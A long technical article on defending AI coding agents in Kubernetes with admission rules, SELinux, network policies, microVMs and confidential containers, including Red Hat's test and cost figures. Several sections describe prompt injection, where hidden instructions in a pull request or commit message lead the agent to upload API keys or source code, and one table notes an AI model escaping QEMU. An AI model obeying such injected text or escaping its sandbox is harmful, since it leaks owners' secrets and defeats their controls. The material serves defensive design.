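A stolen attestation key endangers more than the server it came from. With a key from a fully updated Intel machine, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports for software that ran without any TEE. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU check with a report from a different computer. An attacker could extract a key from their own server and use it to request the coding agent's Git token, even if the company's servers were in a locked room. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only particular processors in places known to be secure. A company that knows which servers it uses can list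 those processors in its verifier's policy.

AMD and Intel don't plan fixes for these attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), published on the day Battering RAM became public, places physical attacks outside what SEV-SNP protects against, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) repeats this for TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. SecurityWeek reports that Intel also pointed to an encryption feature in some Xeon processors that can add protection against Battering RAM. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in current processors.

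These replies are consistent with what the makers had promised, but customers may have understood the promise differently. Confidential containers protect well against an administrator with remote access to a server in a well-guarded data centre. They protect much less well against a small hosting company whose staff can open the server, or a technician who works with an administrator.

Physical access isn't always necessary either. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack in which a malicious host changes how an AMD processor routes memory during startup. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect guests from such a host, but the researchers could read and write a guest's memory and forge its attestation reports, and the attack worked every time. Weaker attacks observe a guest without decrypting its memory.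 AMD's *TDXRay* describes a tool that traces which parts of memory a TDX guest uses, and AMD considers such side channels out of scope too.

Attestation can help enforce firmware updates where they exist. For another SEV flaw, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 and a bit in the platform information that indicates them. A verifier can withhold secrets from servers where the bit isn't set.

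### What attestation can't tell about the agent

Attestation proves which software started. A coding agent could pass every check, receive its Git token, and then follow hidden instructions in a pull request to push the source code to an attacker's repository. Its attestation report would still be correct, because the measurement doesn't include the model's decisions.

The hijacked agent may also be able to collect more secrets. Containers get their secrets from the Confidential Data Hub through a local web address, and any code in the pod can use it:

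```
curl http://127.0.0.1:8006/cdh/resource/default/coding-agent/git-token
```

If the KBS's policy lets every attested guest read every secret, an injected command can fetch other agents' keys. The policy should therefore tie each secret to the initdata of the pod that needs it. A safer design keeps the Git token out of the agent's pod and gives it to an egress proxy in a separate confidential container.

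### Checking a deployment

The first check is to read the initdata of a running pod, because the guest policy may differ from the one in the team's files:

```
kubectl -n agents get pod coding-agent -o jsonpath=\
'{.metadata.annotations.io\.katacontainers\.config\.hypervisor\.cc_init_data}' \
  | base64 -d | gunzip
kubectl -n agents exec coding-agent -- id   # must fail
kubectl -n agents logs coding-agent         # must not show the agent's output
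```

Red Hat tests attestation by requesting a harmless value called `attestation-status` from inside the pod. The request should print `success`. Red Hat's instructions use `oc exec`, which a strict guest policy blocks, but an init container can make the request instead. The host can fake anything that Kubernetes reports about the pod, so the team should confirm the result in Trustee's log.

A successful request doesn't show that Trustee would refuse a bad one. For that, the team can request the token from an ordinary computer with Trustee's command-line client:

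```
./kbs-client --url https://trustee.example.com \
  get-resource --path default/coding-agent/git-token
```

Trustee must return "Access denied by policy". Two more tests should end in refusal. If someone adds a comment to the initdata without registering the new hash, the pod must not receive its token. If the pod specifies an unsigned image, the guest must not run it.

The most likely reason for a failed test is a setting left over from development. Red Hat's version of Trustee has a restricted profile for production and a permissive one that grants every request for a secret. With the permissive profile, the setup appears to work because the agent runs in a real TEE and gets its token, but anyone else who can reach the KBS could get it too. A team may also loosen the policy after a test with NVIDIA's sample client ends in a denial. That denial is correct, because the client is designed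 to present false evidence.

Trustee's location matters just as much, because if it runs in the same cluster as the agents, administrators whom the company doesn't trust can change its policy or read its secrets. Copying reference values from a running node is also risky. If the node was already compromised, the company would register the attacker's software as the approved version, and every later check would accept it.

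## Where the layers overlap and where they leave gaps

The coding agent's pod can use all five mechanisms at once, but one flaw may disable several of them. Their combined protection depends on which component enforces each control.

### Where each control acts

| Component | Controls | What can still hold if an attacker takes over the component |
|---|---|---|
| API server | Pod Security Admission, ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, RBAC | Firewalls and attestation services outside the cluster |
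| Host kernel | Seccomp, capabilities, user namespaces, SELinux or AppArmor, most network policies, KVM | Controls on other machines; the memory encryption of confidential containers |
| Guest kernel, or gVisor's Sentry | Pod settings inside the sandbox | SELinux and network policies on the host |
| Virtual machine monitor | Limits on the devices a guest can use | The SELinux label and seccomp filter on the monitor's own process |
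| Egress proxy | Permitted hosts, paths and credentials | The network policy on the proxy's pod |
| Processor | Memory encryption, attestation | Nothing against a hostile host |

Two layers are independent only if no single breach disables both. The host kernel enforces seccomp, SELinux and user namespaces, so an attack that takes over the kernel gets past all three, however carefully they are configured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each layer misses one attack in ten. If their failures were unrelated, one attack in a thousand would get past all three. But if one attack in twenty takes over the kernel, at least one in twenty gets past them.

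The same layers can back each other up against a smaller breach. In Red Hat's test of the networking flaw, SELinux still blocked the attack after the tester removed the seccomp filter. SELinux keeps working when a seccomp rule is missing, but a corrupted kernel disables both.

Most network plugins also put their rules in the host kernel. If agent A takes over its node, it can remove the rules that limit its outgoing connections. The billing database's ingress policy may still work if the database runs on another node, because that node usually enforces it. But agent A can send traffic as any other pod on its node, so if the billing program runs there, the database will accept the connection. This is a good reason to give agents their own nodes.

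A Kata pod has its own guest kernel, so some of these controls no longer depend on the same kernel. In Red Hat's six-layer design for agents, each layer should still work after the one above it fails. Two of the layers are SELinux and OpenShell, an agent sandbox with an egress proxy. Both depend on the host kernel in an ordinary container, but in a Kata pod OpenShell depends on the guest kernel while SELinux still depends on the host kernel. The two Linux kernels may contain the same flaw, but the agent's system calls reach only the guest kernel.

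An attacker can bypass the second kernel through the container runtime. In June 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* listed several flaws in containerd, including one that let a setting in a container image run a command on the node. gVisor didn't protect against these flaws because, according to Google Cloud, containerd handles image labels and device mounts on the host before it starts the sandbox. The attacker needed permission to create pods, so RBAC was the layer that limited who could exploit the flaws.

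KVM, part of the host kernel, is also shared. The Hacker News (2026) reports on Zapscape, a KVM flaw from August that lets an attacker with kernel privileges in a virtual machine run code on the host. It works only where the guest can run its own virtual machines. Google Cloud also warns of a possible escape but has seen no attacks, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-64561* mentions only instability and denial of service. The coding agent doesn't need to start virtual machines, so its guest shouldn't be able to. Nodes that are themselves virtual machines do need this ability to run Kata, so an attacker who takes over such a node could then attack the physical host.

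The API server is also a shared component. An attacker with an administrator's token could lower a namespace's Pod Security level, delete its network policies and start a pod without gVisor, using three valid requests and no kernel flaw.

### Red Hat's test of two layers

In July 2026, Eitan Geiger of Red Hat published a test of which attacks Kata and OpenShell stop, separately and together. He started three pods on OpenShift 4.21 with the same container image, open-source coding agent (OpenCode) and connection to a Gemma model in the cluster. One pod ran in a Kata virtual machine without OpenShell, another in OpenShell on the ordinary container runtime, and the third in OpenShell inside a Kata virtual machine.

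In the first attack, an exfiltration, Geiger prepared a harmless-looking patch and used its commit message to instruct the agent to send its environment variables, including API keys, to a "compliance dashboard". The dashboard was a listener pod in the same namespace that logged everything it received. Geiger assumed that a model would sooner or later obey such an instruction, so in the test he ran the upload command directly in each pod instead of asking the model to read the patch.

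The listener received all the variables from the Kata-only pod. In the two pods with OpenShell, the proxy blocked the request because its policy allowed only the model's address.

The second attack used CVE-2026-31431, a kernel flaw that let an attacker alter cached files shared between containers. Linux keeps copies of recently read files in memory, and containers started from the same image on one node normally share those copies. Geiger's image contained a marker file with the word `INTACT`, and the attack tried to change the word's first four letters.

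After each attempt, Geiger read the marker from a fresh pod, because a changed marker inside the attacked pod wouldn't prove that the damage had spread. The fresh pod used the same image, the same node and the ordinary runtime. He also cleared the node's file cache between attempts so that one result couldn't affect the next.

In the OpenShell-only pod, the marker changed, and the verification pod read the changed version. In both pods with Kata, the marker stayed intact everywhere.

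| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload of environment variables | Data leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| CVE-2026-31431 | Blocked | Marker changed in another container | Blocked |

Red Hat's table lists the middle result of the second attack as "HOST COMPROMISED", but in the test one container only changed a harmless file that another container read. Geiger didn't demonstrate control of the node, though it's plausible, since Google Cloud warns that attackers could use the flaw to gain root or escape a container.

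### Limits of the test

Red Hat sells the Kata-based product in the test and plans to add OpenShell to its AI platform, so it benefits from the conclusion that customers need both. However, it published the deployment files and scripts, so others can repeat the test.

Each result is a single outcome, so the tests don't establish success rates. This matters little for the kernel flaw, which Red Hat says can be exploited every time on an unpatched kernel. It matters more for the proxy, which blocked one plain request to an address that wasn't on its allowlist. A real attacker would try other requests, including some to allowed addresses. Geiger's test also left out the model, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would have followed the patch's instructions.

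The choice of attacks also made the result predictable. Kata doesn't filter connections and OpenShell doesn't replace the kernel, so each product failed at something its makers never claimed it could do. The useful findings are that the two products ran together in one pod and that OpenShell's own system-call and file restrictions didn't stop the attack on this kernel flaw.

Geiger ran the attacks separately, but a real attacker could combine them. In the pod with both products, OpenShell's proxy shared the guest kernel with the agent, a weakness that Red Hat acknowledges. If an attacker used another flaw to take over the guest kernel, the virtual machine would still protect the node, but the attacker could switch off the proxy and upload the keys. A network policy outside the virtual machine would close this gap.

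The node was also missing an update. Red Hat lists 4.21.14 as the first 4.21 release with the kernel fix. If the test cluster had run that version, the second attack should have failed in all three pods.

Red Hat didn't test a pod with an ordinary default-deny NetworkPolicy, a pod running in gVisor or a confidential container, so its results can't show whether a company needs these two products or could get the same protection from simpler ones.

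### Whether a plain network policy would have stopped the leak

It almost certainly would have. OpenShell's policy allowed one destination, the model's service on port 8000 in the `vllm` namespace. The following NetworkPolicy expresses nearly the same rule, assuming that the agent's pods have the label `app: opencode` and the model's pods also listen on port 8000:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
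kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: model-only
  namespace: openshell-poc
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: opencode
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
  egress:
  - to:
    - namespaceSelector:
        matchLabels:
          kubernetes.io/metadata.name: vllm
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 8000
```

With this policy and a rule for DNS, the agent couldn't have connected to the listener on port 9999, even though both were in the same namespace. The policy would also have blocked the upload from the Kata-only pod because, according to Red Hat, the upload left the virtual machine through the normal pod network.

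The test therefore supports filtering outgoing connections but doesn't show that OpenShell does it better than a standard policy. If the model were outside the cluster, OpenShift's EgressFirewall could allow it by name. OpenShell's advantages are its rules for individual programs, request paths and credentials. To test those, Red Hat would have had to send the keys to an attacker's account on an approved host, which a NetworkPolicy would have allowed.

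### Whether a seccomp rule would have stopped the kernel flaw

An attacker could use the flaw only through the kernel's cryptographic interface, so a seccomp filter that blocked the interface might have helped. OpenShell's seccomp filter didn't block it. In its account of the test, Red Hat argues that blocking the interface would break TLS libraries, which encrypt network connections.

Other advisories contradict this. CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026), from the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, recommends the seccomp rule for all containers, whether or not the kernel is patched. It adds that disabling the affected kernel module has no effect on OpenSSL, GnuTLS or SSH, and may affect only programs configured to use the interface directly. Red Hat's instructions for OpenShift on Azure describe such use as uncommon and list no other known side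 effects. Test suites that use the interface would fail, but few projects have such tests.

CERT-EU overstates the rule's protection when it concludes that the rule prevents exploitation, because an attacker can get around it with the older system call that Docker had trouble blocking. SELinux, like AppArmor, can block both routes. Docker's published SELinux rule works only if an administrator loads it and runs Docker with SELinux support on. GCVE's *Deny alg_socket to Containers with SELinux to Mitigate CVE‑2026‑31431* describes one administrator's test, in which a similar rule kept OpenSSL in a container from opening the interface.

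A seccomp rule would have stopped the simplest form of the attack, and an SELinux rule would have been better, but somebody has to know about the flaw before writing either one. The flaw had been in Linux since 2017. According to Red Hat, the finder published a working attack on 29 April 2026. When CERT-EU wrote its advisory the next day, it knew of no distribution that had shipped a corrected kernel. Red Hat says the first fix for one of its products followed on 4 May.

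A second kernel can protect pods without such advance knowledge. Between 28 April and 14 May, Google Cloud published six bulletins for its Kubernetes service about Linux kernel flaws, and it states in all six that pods in gVisor weren't affected. According to four of the bulletins, default pod settings also protected against at least one flaw if the pod kept its seccomp filter and didn't have the `NET_ADMIN` capability. Those settings didn't protect against CVE-2026-31431. Google sells gVisor as a service, and these are its own assessments rather than published attack tests, but they cover more flaws than Red Hat's single attack.

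### How much of the result came from virtiofs

Kata's file sharing may have been the main protection against the kernel flaw, although Red Hat credits Kata's virtual machine. The marker didn't change even inside the guest. If only the hypervisor had contained the attack, the marker should have changed there and stayed intact on the host.

Geiger attributes this result to virtiofs, which the guest uses to read the container's files from the host. Virtiofs doesn't give the guest access to the host's cached copies, and the attack found nothing it could alter. He adds that if a similar attack did change the guest's own copies, the host and other pods wouldn't see the change, because the virtual machine has separate memory. That argument is sound given how virtual machines work, but his test didn't check it because the attack never changed the guest's copies.

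Other Kata set-ups might behave differently. If the image is on a virtual disk, as Firecracker requires, the guest kernel reads it with an ordinary file system and caches its own copies. The attack might then succeed inside the guest and affect the pod's other containers, though the host's copies should stay intact. Virtiofs also has an optional mode, DAX, that maps the host's cached files into the guest's memory for speed, and Red Hat's result may not apply with DAX on. Repeating the test with a virtual disk and a verification pod would show how much protection the hypervisor provides on its own.

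### The five mechanisms and the five harms

In this table, "tested" means somebody has published an attack on the mechanism or a trial of it, "argued" means the protection follows from the design, and "absent" means the mechanism doesn't address the harm.

| Mechanism | Taking over the node | Reaching other pods | Exfiltration | Misusing credentials | Node operator reading data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
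| Admission rules and the settings they require | Tested: stopped the networking flaw | Argued | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| SELinux | Tested: stopped the 2019 runc flaw | Tested for files, absent for connections | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Network policies | Absent | Argued | Argued; tested only for OpenShell's proxy | Absent at approved services | Absent |
| Separate kernel | Tested: held in Red Hat's test, but an AI model escaped from QEMU | Tested for shared cached files, absent for connections | Absent: the upload succeeded | Absent | Absent |
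| Confidential containers | Argued, through their virtual machine | Argued, through their virtual machine | Absent | Absent | Argued; researchers have broken it in tests |

The results in most of the tested cells come from only one or two attacks. The network policy row has the weakest evidence, although network policies require few resources and it is easy to test whether they block an unlisted connection.

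The usual SELinux container policy allows ordinary network connections, and the upload from the Kata-only pod succeeded on OpenShift, where SELinux is on by default. The table therefore lists protection against exfiltration as absent for SELinux, although Red Hat's description of its six layers suggests that SELinux would also stop a compromised agent from contacting an outside server.

Podala Narasimha published a larger matrix in October 2026. It compares ten threats with seven technical layers and a governance layer, and marks each layer as a primary control, a supporting control or no control for each threat. He reports no measurements and describes the marks as his own assessment. He marks network controls and keeping secrets away from the agent as primary controls against exfiltration, but gives execution isolation no mark. This is consistent with the leak from Red Hat's Kata-only pod.

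His entry for code that escapes from its sandbox is less convincing. He lists the primary controls as a second kernel and monitoring software that watches system calls on the node. But that software can't observe the agent's own calls in gVisor or Kata, so one of his examples, a rule that kills any sandbox process that opens a service account token, probably wouldn't work from the host. He gives admission rules no mark against escapes, although his text says they close the most direct routes from a pod to its node.

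The matrix also has no layer for SELinux, and it has no row for a hostile node operator because Podala Narasimha trusts the node. He considers two controls independent if different components enforce them. That is a reasonable start, but one kernel flaw can defeat both a network plugin and a seccomp filter, even though they are different components.

### Root inside a microVM

The coding agent sometimes needs root to install system packages. In a Kata pod, root controls the guest kernel rather than the host's, so a team may want to relax the pod's restrictions. The Kubernetes documentation says that restricting privileges is less necessary when a workload is isolated from the underlying kernel. But it recommends no particular security level for sandboxed pods, because the right level depends on the sandbox and Kubernetes has no standard definition of a sandboxed pod.

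Baseline is a sensible level for this agent. It allows root and the capabilities that package managers need, and it still forbids three settings that affect the host even with Kata:

- A `hostPath` volume gives the guest a directory of the node's disk through virtiofs, and root in the guest may be able to write there.
- `hostNetwork` asks for the node's own network, where most plugins don't apply the pod's network policies.
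- `privileged` can pass the node's devices to the guest, unless an administrator has turned this off in containerd.

Relaxing the rules also weakens security inside the guest. An agent with few privileges must exploit the guest kernel before it can attack the virtual machine monitor or KVM with full freedom. An agent with a capability such as `SYS_ADMIN` is already much closer to controlling the guest kernel. Baseline doesn't allow that capability, and package installation doesn't need it.

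The relaxed pods should have their own namespace with a rule that requires Kata:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: require-kata
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
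      has(object.spec.runtimeClassName) &&
      object.spec.runtimeClassName == 'kata-qemu'
    message: pods in this namespace must use kata-qemu
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: require-kata
spec:
  policyName: require-kata
  validationActions: [Deny]
  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
        kubernetes.io/metadata.name: agents-root
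```

This combination makes one layer depend on another. If an administrator misconfigures containerd so that `kata-qemu` starts ordinary containers, the agent runs as root on the host kernel. The Restricted level would have made this mistake much less dangerous. An init container that checks which kernel the pod runs on therefore matters more here than for an agent without root.

### Network policies around virtual machines

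A Kata pod on its own node works well with network policies. The agent's packets leave the guest through a virtual network card and enter the pod's network on the node, where the network plugin checks them. If the agent takes over the guest kernel, it can change the guest's network settings and disable any firewall there, but the rules on the node stay in force. In an ordinary container, an agent that took over the kernel could remove those rules too.

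Peer pods run in virtual machines outside the node. A tunnel normally carries a pod's traffic between its virtual machine and the node, where the network plugin can check it. But an agent that controls the guest kernel could bypass the tunnel by using the virtual machine's direct connection to the cloud network.

The cloud's firewall should limit that connection to the cluster's nodes and the few services the guest itself needs, such as the image registry. The virtual machine also shouldn't have a cloud account with any permissions, because the provider's metadata service may hand out credentials over the direct connection. Connection tests run inside a container don't cover this route, so an administrator has to run them from the virtual machine's operating system in a test copy.

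### Network policies on a node the company doesn't trust

When a company rents its nodes, the node operator controls the kernel that enforces the network policies. The policies may still restrain a hijacked agent, but a company that doesn't trust the operator can't count on it to leave them in place.

Suppose the coding agent runs in a confidential container, and the operator wants its source code. Memory encryption prevents the operator from reading the code directly, but the operator can remove the network policy that blocks uploads to an outside server, then open a pull request with hidden instructions to upload the code there. The agent obeys, and the code leaves the encrypted memory over an ordinary connection, which attestation doesn't detect.

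The operator can disable a filter on the node but couldn't reach one inside the guest, and attestation could confirm that the guest filter was there at the start. But the agent shares the guest kernel with that filter and could switch it off after taking over the kernel. Using both filters protects against the operator or the agent acting alone. If they work together, only the guest filter is left, so the agent should have as few privileges as possible. Some of the agent's secrets, such as the Git token, can stay in a proxy in a separate confidential container, but the agent itself has to hold the source code.

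The processor's own protection can also fail without physical access to the server. In August 2026, Google Cloud warned that flaws in the firmware of Intel's TDX could let a privileged host bypass attestation checks or decrypt a guest's memory, which policies and filters can't prevent.

### Misuse of access the agent was properly given

None of the five mechanisms stops an agent from misusing its permitted access. For example, a hidden instruction could lead the coding agent to add a subtle security flaw to a fix in the `shop` repository. Podala Narasimha lists such harmful pull requests as a remaining risk and concludes that only the quality of the review controls it. He also names the model's API as a route for leaks.

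A team can still reduce what a hijacked agent can do. Podala Narasimha uses a test popularised by the programmer Simon Willison, who warns against combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate externally in one session. The coding agent has all three when it works on an outsider's pull request. The team could run those pull requests through a separate agent that sees only the public code and can't push, and use the agent with access to private repositories only for work its own staff submit. The separate agent is less useful because somebody else must apply its corrections.

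### An acceptance test that switches off one layer at a time

If an attack fails with every layer on, the test shows only that at least one layer works. Podala Narasimha proposes disabling the layers above each control and confirming that the control alone prevents the harm. He hasn't run these tests, but a team can adapt the idea to its own agent.

The test needs a separate namespace and a node without other workloads, but no real exploits. Marker files, a listener pod like Red Hat's and a fake Git token can stand in for the things an attacker would want. Each attempt needs a control run in which it succeeds. Otherwise, an attempt that fails because of a mistyped address could look like one that a policy blocked.

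| Switched off | Attempt | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Admission rules | Mount agent B's workspace in agent A's pod and read a marker file | SELinux denies the read |
| SELinux | Create the same pod | The API server refuses it |
| Network policies | Send a marker to an outside server without using the proxy | A firewall outside the cluster blocks it |
| Egress proxy | Download the repository | The connection fails |
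| Second kernel | Run `unshare --user true` in the agent's pod | The seccomp filter refuses it |
| Trusted execution environment | Request the fake Git token from Trustee | Trustee refuses it |

To switch off the admission rules, an administrator sets the test namespace to `privileged` and removes any ValidatingAdmissionPolicy bindings that cover it. The pod can then mount the other agent's files from the node:

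```yaml
volumes:
- name: other-agent
  hostPath:
    path: /var/lib/kubelet/pods/POD_UID/volumes/kubernetes.io~empty-dir/workspace
```

`POD_UID` is the ID of agent B's pod, which should run on the test node as an ordinary container. Both agents run as user 1000, so file ownership won't stop the read and only SELinux can. On OpenShift the read will probably succeed if both agents share a namespace, because they then have the same SELinux categories. For the SELinux row, the administrator restores the admission rules and runs `setenforce 0` on the test node. The control is the same read with both layers off, which should succeed.

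Removing the network policies will often cause a leak, because the agent can go around the proxy and many companies have no other filter. If it does, the team should either add a firewall outside the cluster or accept that its network protection has no backup. It should also check what the agent could send. If the proxy holds the credentials, the upload contains only placeholders for them.

To run the test pod without its second kernel, the administrator removes `runtimeClassName` and any init container that checks for gVisor or Kata. The administrator then runs `unshare` in the pod to try to create a new user namespace, which the default seccomp filter blocks. If the command succeeds, the pod has been relying on its second kernel alone.

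The team should restore each layer before switching off the next, and repeat the whole test after upgrades to Kubernetes, the network plugin or the container runtime.

In the last attempt, every layer is on, and the agent uses a valid token for a test repository to push a small change that a reviewer ought to reject. The push will succeed because the agent is allowed to make it. If the change then reaches the main branch without objection, the team needs to change the repository's review rules or the token's permissions.

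## When a microVM or confidential computing is worth its cost

A microVM or confidential container can cost more than the damage it prevents, even if it passes every acceptance test. Researchers have measured the slowdown and extra memory use. The work of running the extra software is harder to measure and probably costs more.

### Speed of builds, calculations and network traffic

In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) compared runtimes on one physical server with an eight-core Intel Xeon processor and 16 GB of memory. They work for Edera, which sells a competing hypervisor, so their figures are more useful for comparing the other products with one another than with Edera's.

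| | Docker | gVisor | Kata with Dragonball | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, image already on the node | 0.57 s | 0.68 s | 1.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Calculating primes, events per second | 368 | 367 | 367 | 184 |
| Building a Linux kernel, relative to Docker | 1 | 1.7 to 2.6 times as long | 1.6 to 2.2 times as long | Did not run |

The build times are ranges because the text says by what percentage Edera was "faster", which can be read in two ways.

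Pure calculation is as fast in gVisor and Kata as in an ordinary container, because the program runs directly on the processor. Moore and Zenla think Firecracker's figure is low because it used its four virtual processors poorly, and their set-up didn't let them adjust this.

The kernel build is the closest of these tests to a coding agent's work, because installing packages and running tests also involve starting many processes and opening many files. Kata and Firecracker started processes faster than Docker, but Kata was slower at the whole build, so a team should time its own project's installation and tests in each runtime. In a web server test, gVisor took 220 ms and Docker took 15 ms. That difference matters for an agent that serves web traffic, but the coding agent makes few requests.

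A slower build slows the whole job by a smaller factor, because the agent also spends time waiting for the model. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured 144 coding tasks and found that tools and start-up took 55 to 60% of the time. If tools and start-up take 1.7 times as long, the whole job takes about 1.4 times as long. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that coding tasks spent most of their time waiting for the model, which would make the slowdown smaller.

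On a crowded node, a microVM can be faster than an ordinary container. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran a memory test alongside up to seven neighbours. The ordinary container slowed down as neighbours were added, while the Firecracker guest was unaffected once it had started. gVisor was slower than the ordinary container from the beginning.

Start-up times from different tests are hard to compare. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) list about 300 ms for Docker, 200 ms for gVisor and 100 ms for Firecracker, which reverses the order in the table. The Firecracker figure probably covers only booting the virtual machine, as in the Firecracker developers' 2020 paper, whereas Moore and Zenla timed everything until the container was running. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) notes that storage, network mode and processor settings also change such results, and recommends testing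 on identical hardware with equal resources.

### Start-up time in short and long sessions

Start-up time matters more the shorter the agent's run. A chat assistant might need a sandbox for five seconds to run one script, while a coding agent might work on a pull request for an hour.

| Set-up | Start-up | Compared with a 5-second session | Compared with a 1-hour session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | 0.57 s | 11% | 0.02% |
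| gVisor | 0.68 s | 14% | 0.02% |
| Kata with Dragonball | 1.9 s | 38% | 0.05% |
| Firecracker | 2.4 s | 48% | 0.07% |
| Confidential container on Intel TDX | 8.85 s | 177% | 0.25% |
| Ordinary container, image not on the node | 17.4 s | 348% | 0.48% |

The TDX figure comes from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who timed a minimal container on a different server (*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*). The last row comes from Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*. Their image contained three Python packages, including PyTorch, a large machine-learning library, and the server fetched it over a 1 Gbit/s link.

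For the coding agent, none of these delays is a reason to choose one runtime over another. When sessions are short, putting the image on every node in advance saves far more time than replacing Kata with Docker, because downloading and unpacking the custom part of the image took 15.0 of the 17.4 seconds.

### How many agents fit on a node

Kubernetes reserves memory for the pod and for the sandbox around it:

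```
pods per node = node memory / (pod memory + overhead), rounded down
```

The RuntimeClass sets the overhead, and published values vary widely. Kubernetes' *Pod Overhead* uses 120 MiB in its example for Kata with Firecracker. An old blog post by fangfenghuang, *kata cgroup及资源限制*, shows a configuration with 160 MiB. Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Deploying on bare metal*, written for an older release, shows 500 MiB. Microsoft lists 128 MiB for a pod with 1 GiB and 374 MiB for one with 4 GiB, but its RuntimeClass reserves 600 MiB by default.

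For a node with 64 GiB, the numbers are:

| Overhead per pod | Agents with 1 GiB | Agents with 4 GiB |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary container) | 64 | 16 |
| 120 MiB | 57 | 15 |
| 160 MiB | 55 | 15 |
| 128 or 374 MiB, depending on size | 56 | 14 |
| 500 MiB | 43 | 14 |
| 600 MiB | 40 | 13 |

In practice every number is a little lower, because the node's own programs need memory too. Kata Containers' *Helm Configuration* shows where to set the overhead but doesn't list the current defaults, so it is best to read the value from the cluster:

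```
kubectl get runtimeclass kata-qemu -o jsonpath='{.overhead.podFixed}'
```

The output also includes a processor reservation, which can be the tighter limit. If the node has 16 processors and each agent requests a quarter of one, 64 agents fit without overhead. If Kata reserves another quarter per pod, as in the Kubernetes example, only 32 fit. The coding agent's specification reserves two processors, so the same node holds eight coding agents in ordinary containers and seven in Kata.

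A low overhead setting makes Kubernetes reserve less memory for a virtual machine but doesn't make the machine smaller. If the sandbox then uses more than the reservation allows, the kernel may kill the pod. On Microsoft's service, the guest kernel and Kata's agent also take memory from the pod's share, so a program that needs a full 1 GiB needs a pod with more than 1 GiB.

Ordinary containers can share memory they aren't using, an advantage the table also leaves out. *AgentCgroup* found that each agent steadily used about 185 MB, with short bursts that could peak at 15.4 times the average. A team can therefore reserve less memory than each agent's limit and rely on the bursts not coinciding. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) describes running up to 18 agents at once in Docker containers on a machine with 64 GiB. Each process could use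 up to about 5.7 GiB, so even one process per agent at that limit would have needed 103 GiB.

This is harder with microVMs. In Microsoft's reference values, a virtual machine with 4 GiB occupies all of it. Firecracker takes memory from the host only when the guest first uses it, but the host usually doesn't get that memory back after the burst. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) changes the guest kernel and Firecracker so that the guest reports when a tool has finished and its memory is free. In tests with three coding agents, this cut the host memory attributable to the agents by 34 to 45% and made jobs take 1 to 5% longer. Tide is a research prototype, so teams planning capacity today should assume that each microVM stays at its peak memory use.

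Confidential containers need the most memory. Yang and colleagues, who are building a competing system, measured about 2,075 MB for each idle pod, which limits a 64 GB server to about 30 pods. Because the pods were idle, a real program could probably have used part of that memory. But the coding agent, with its image unpacked in memory, needs a 16 GiB virtual machine, and a 64 GiB node has room for only three of these.

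### What a warm pool buys

Royal (2025), Google's product manager for its Kubernetes service, claims in *Introducing Agent Sandbox* that a warm pool of idle sandboxes brings start times below one second, an improvement of up to 90% over starting without one.

The right pool size depends on how often users request a sandbox and how long a replacement takes to start. At ten requests a minute and 1.9 seconds per start, an average of 0.3 replacements are starting at any moment. Because requests arrive at random, the pool needs more sandboxes than this average. If arrivals follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent requests, three sandboxes are enough to have one ready for 99% of requests. If the node first has to download the image, a start takes 17.4 seconds and the pool needs eight.

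Suppose a 64 GiB node costs $1 an hour. For the chat assistant, three idle sandboxes, each with 1 GiB of memory and 160 MiB of overhead, occupy 3.5 GiB, which costs $1.30 a day. Over eight hours, the pool saves users a total of two and a half hours of waiting. The coding agent's sandboxes are larger, so three of them occupy 12.5 GiB and cost $4.70 a day. The coding agent doesn't need a warm pool, because at 200 pull requests a day the pool would save only about six minutes in total, and nobody is watching the agent start.

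Snapshots can reduce the idle memory. Google's Kubernetes service can save a running sandbox, suspend it and restore it later. Sivaraman and colleagues took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds to restore containers from snapshots with a Python package already loaded, and at least 1.00 second to load the same packages from disk. Their system uses ordinary container isolation, so these times don't apply to microVMs. In 30.8% of the agent sessions they studied, the agent loaded new packages after its first step, so snapshots can't contain everything.

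### Machines and people

The cloud price depends mostly on whether the nodes can run virtual machines. According to The Stack, Kata on Amazon's Kubernetes service needs bare-metal machines. Moore and Zenla put their price at more than $4 an hour in early 2025, or at least $35,000 a year for one machine. That may be a fair price per agent for a company that can fill the machine, but a company with ten agents pays the same amount.

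Nested virtualisation avoids this by running Kata inside an ordinary rented virtual machine. Red Hat now offers it on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud as a cheaper alternative to peer pods, but only as a preview without full support. gVisor's main financial advantage is that it needs neither nested virtualisation nor peer pods.

Kata also takes staff time. According to Kata Containers, its installer runs privileged containers on the nodes, and the nodes must let it load kernel modules. Someone has to track security updates for the guest kernel and the virtual machine monitor, find out why a test fails only in the sandbox, and replace monitoring that no longer works from the node. Kata keeps local settings in separate files so that an upgrade doesn't overwrite them, which saves some of this work.

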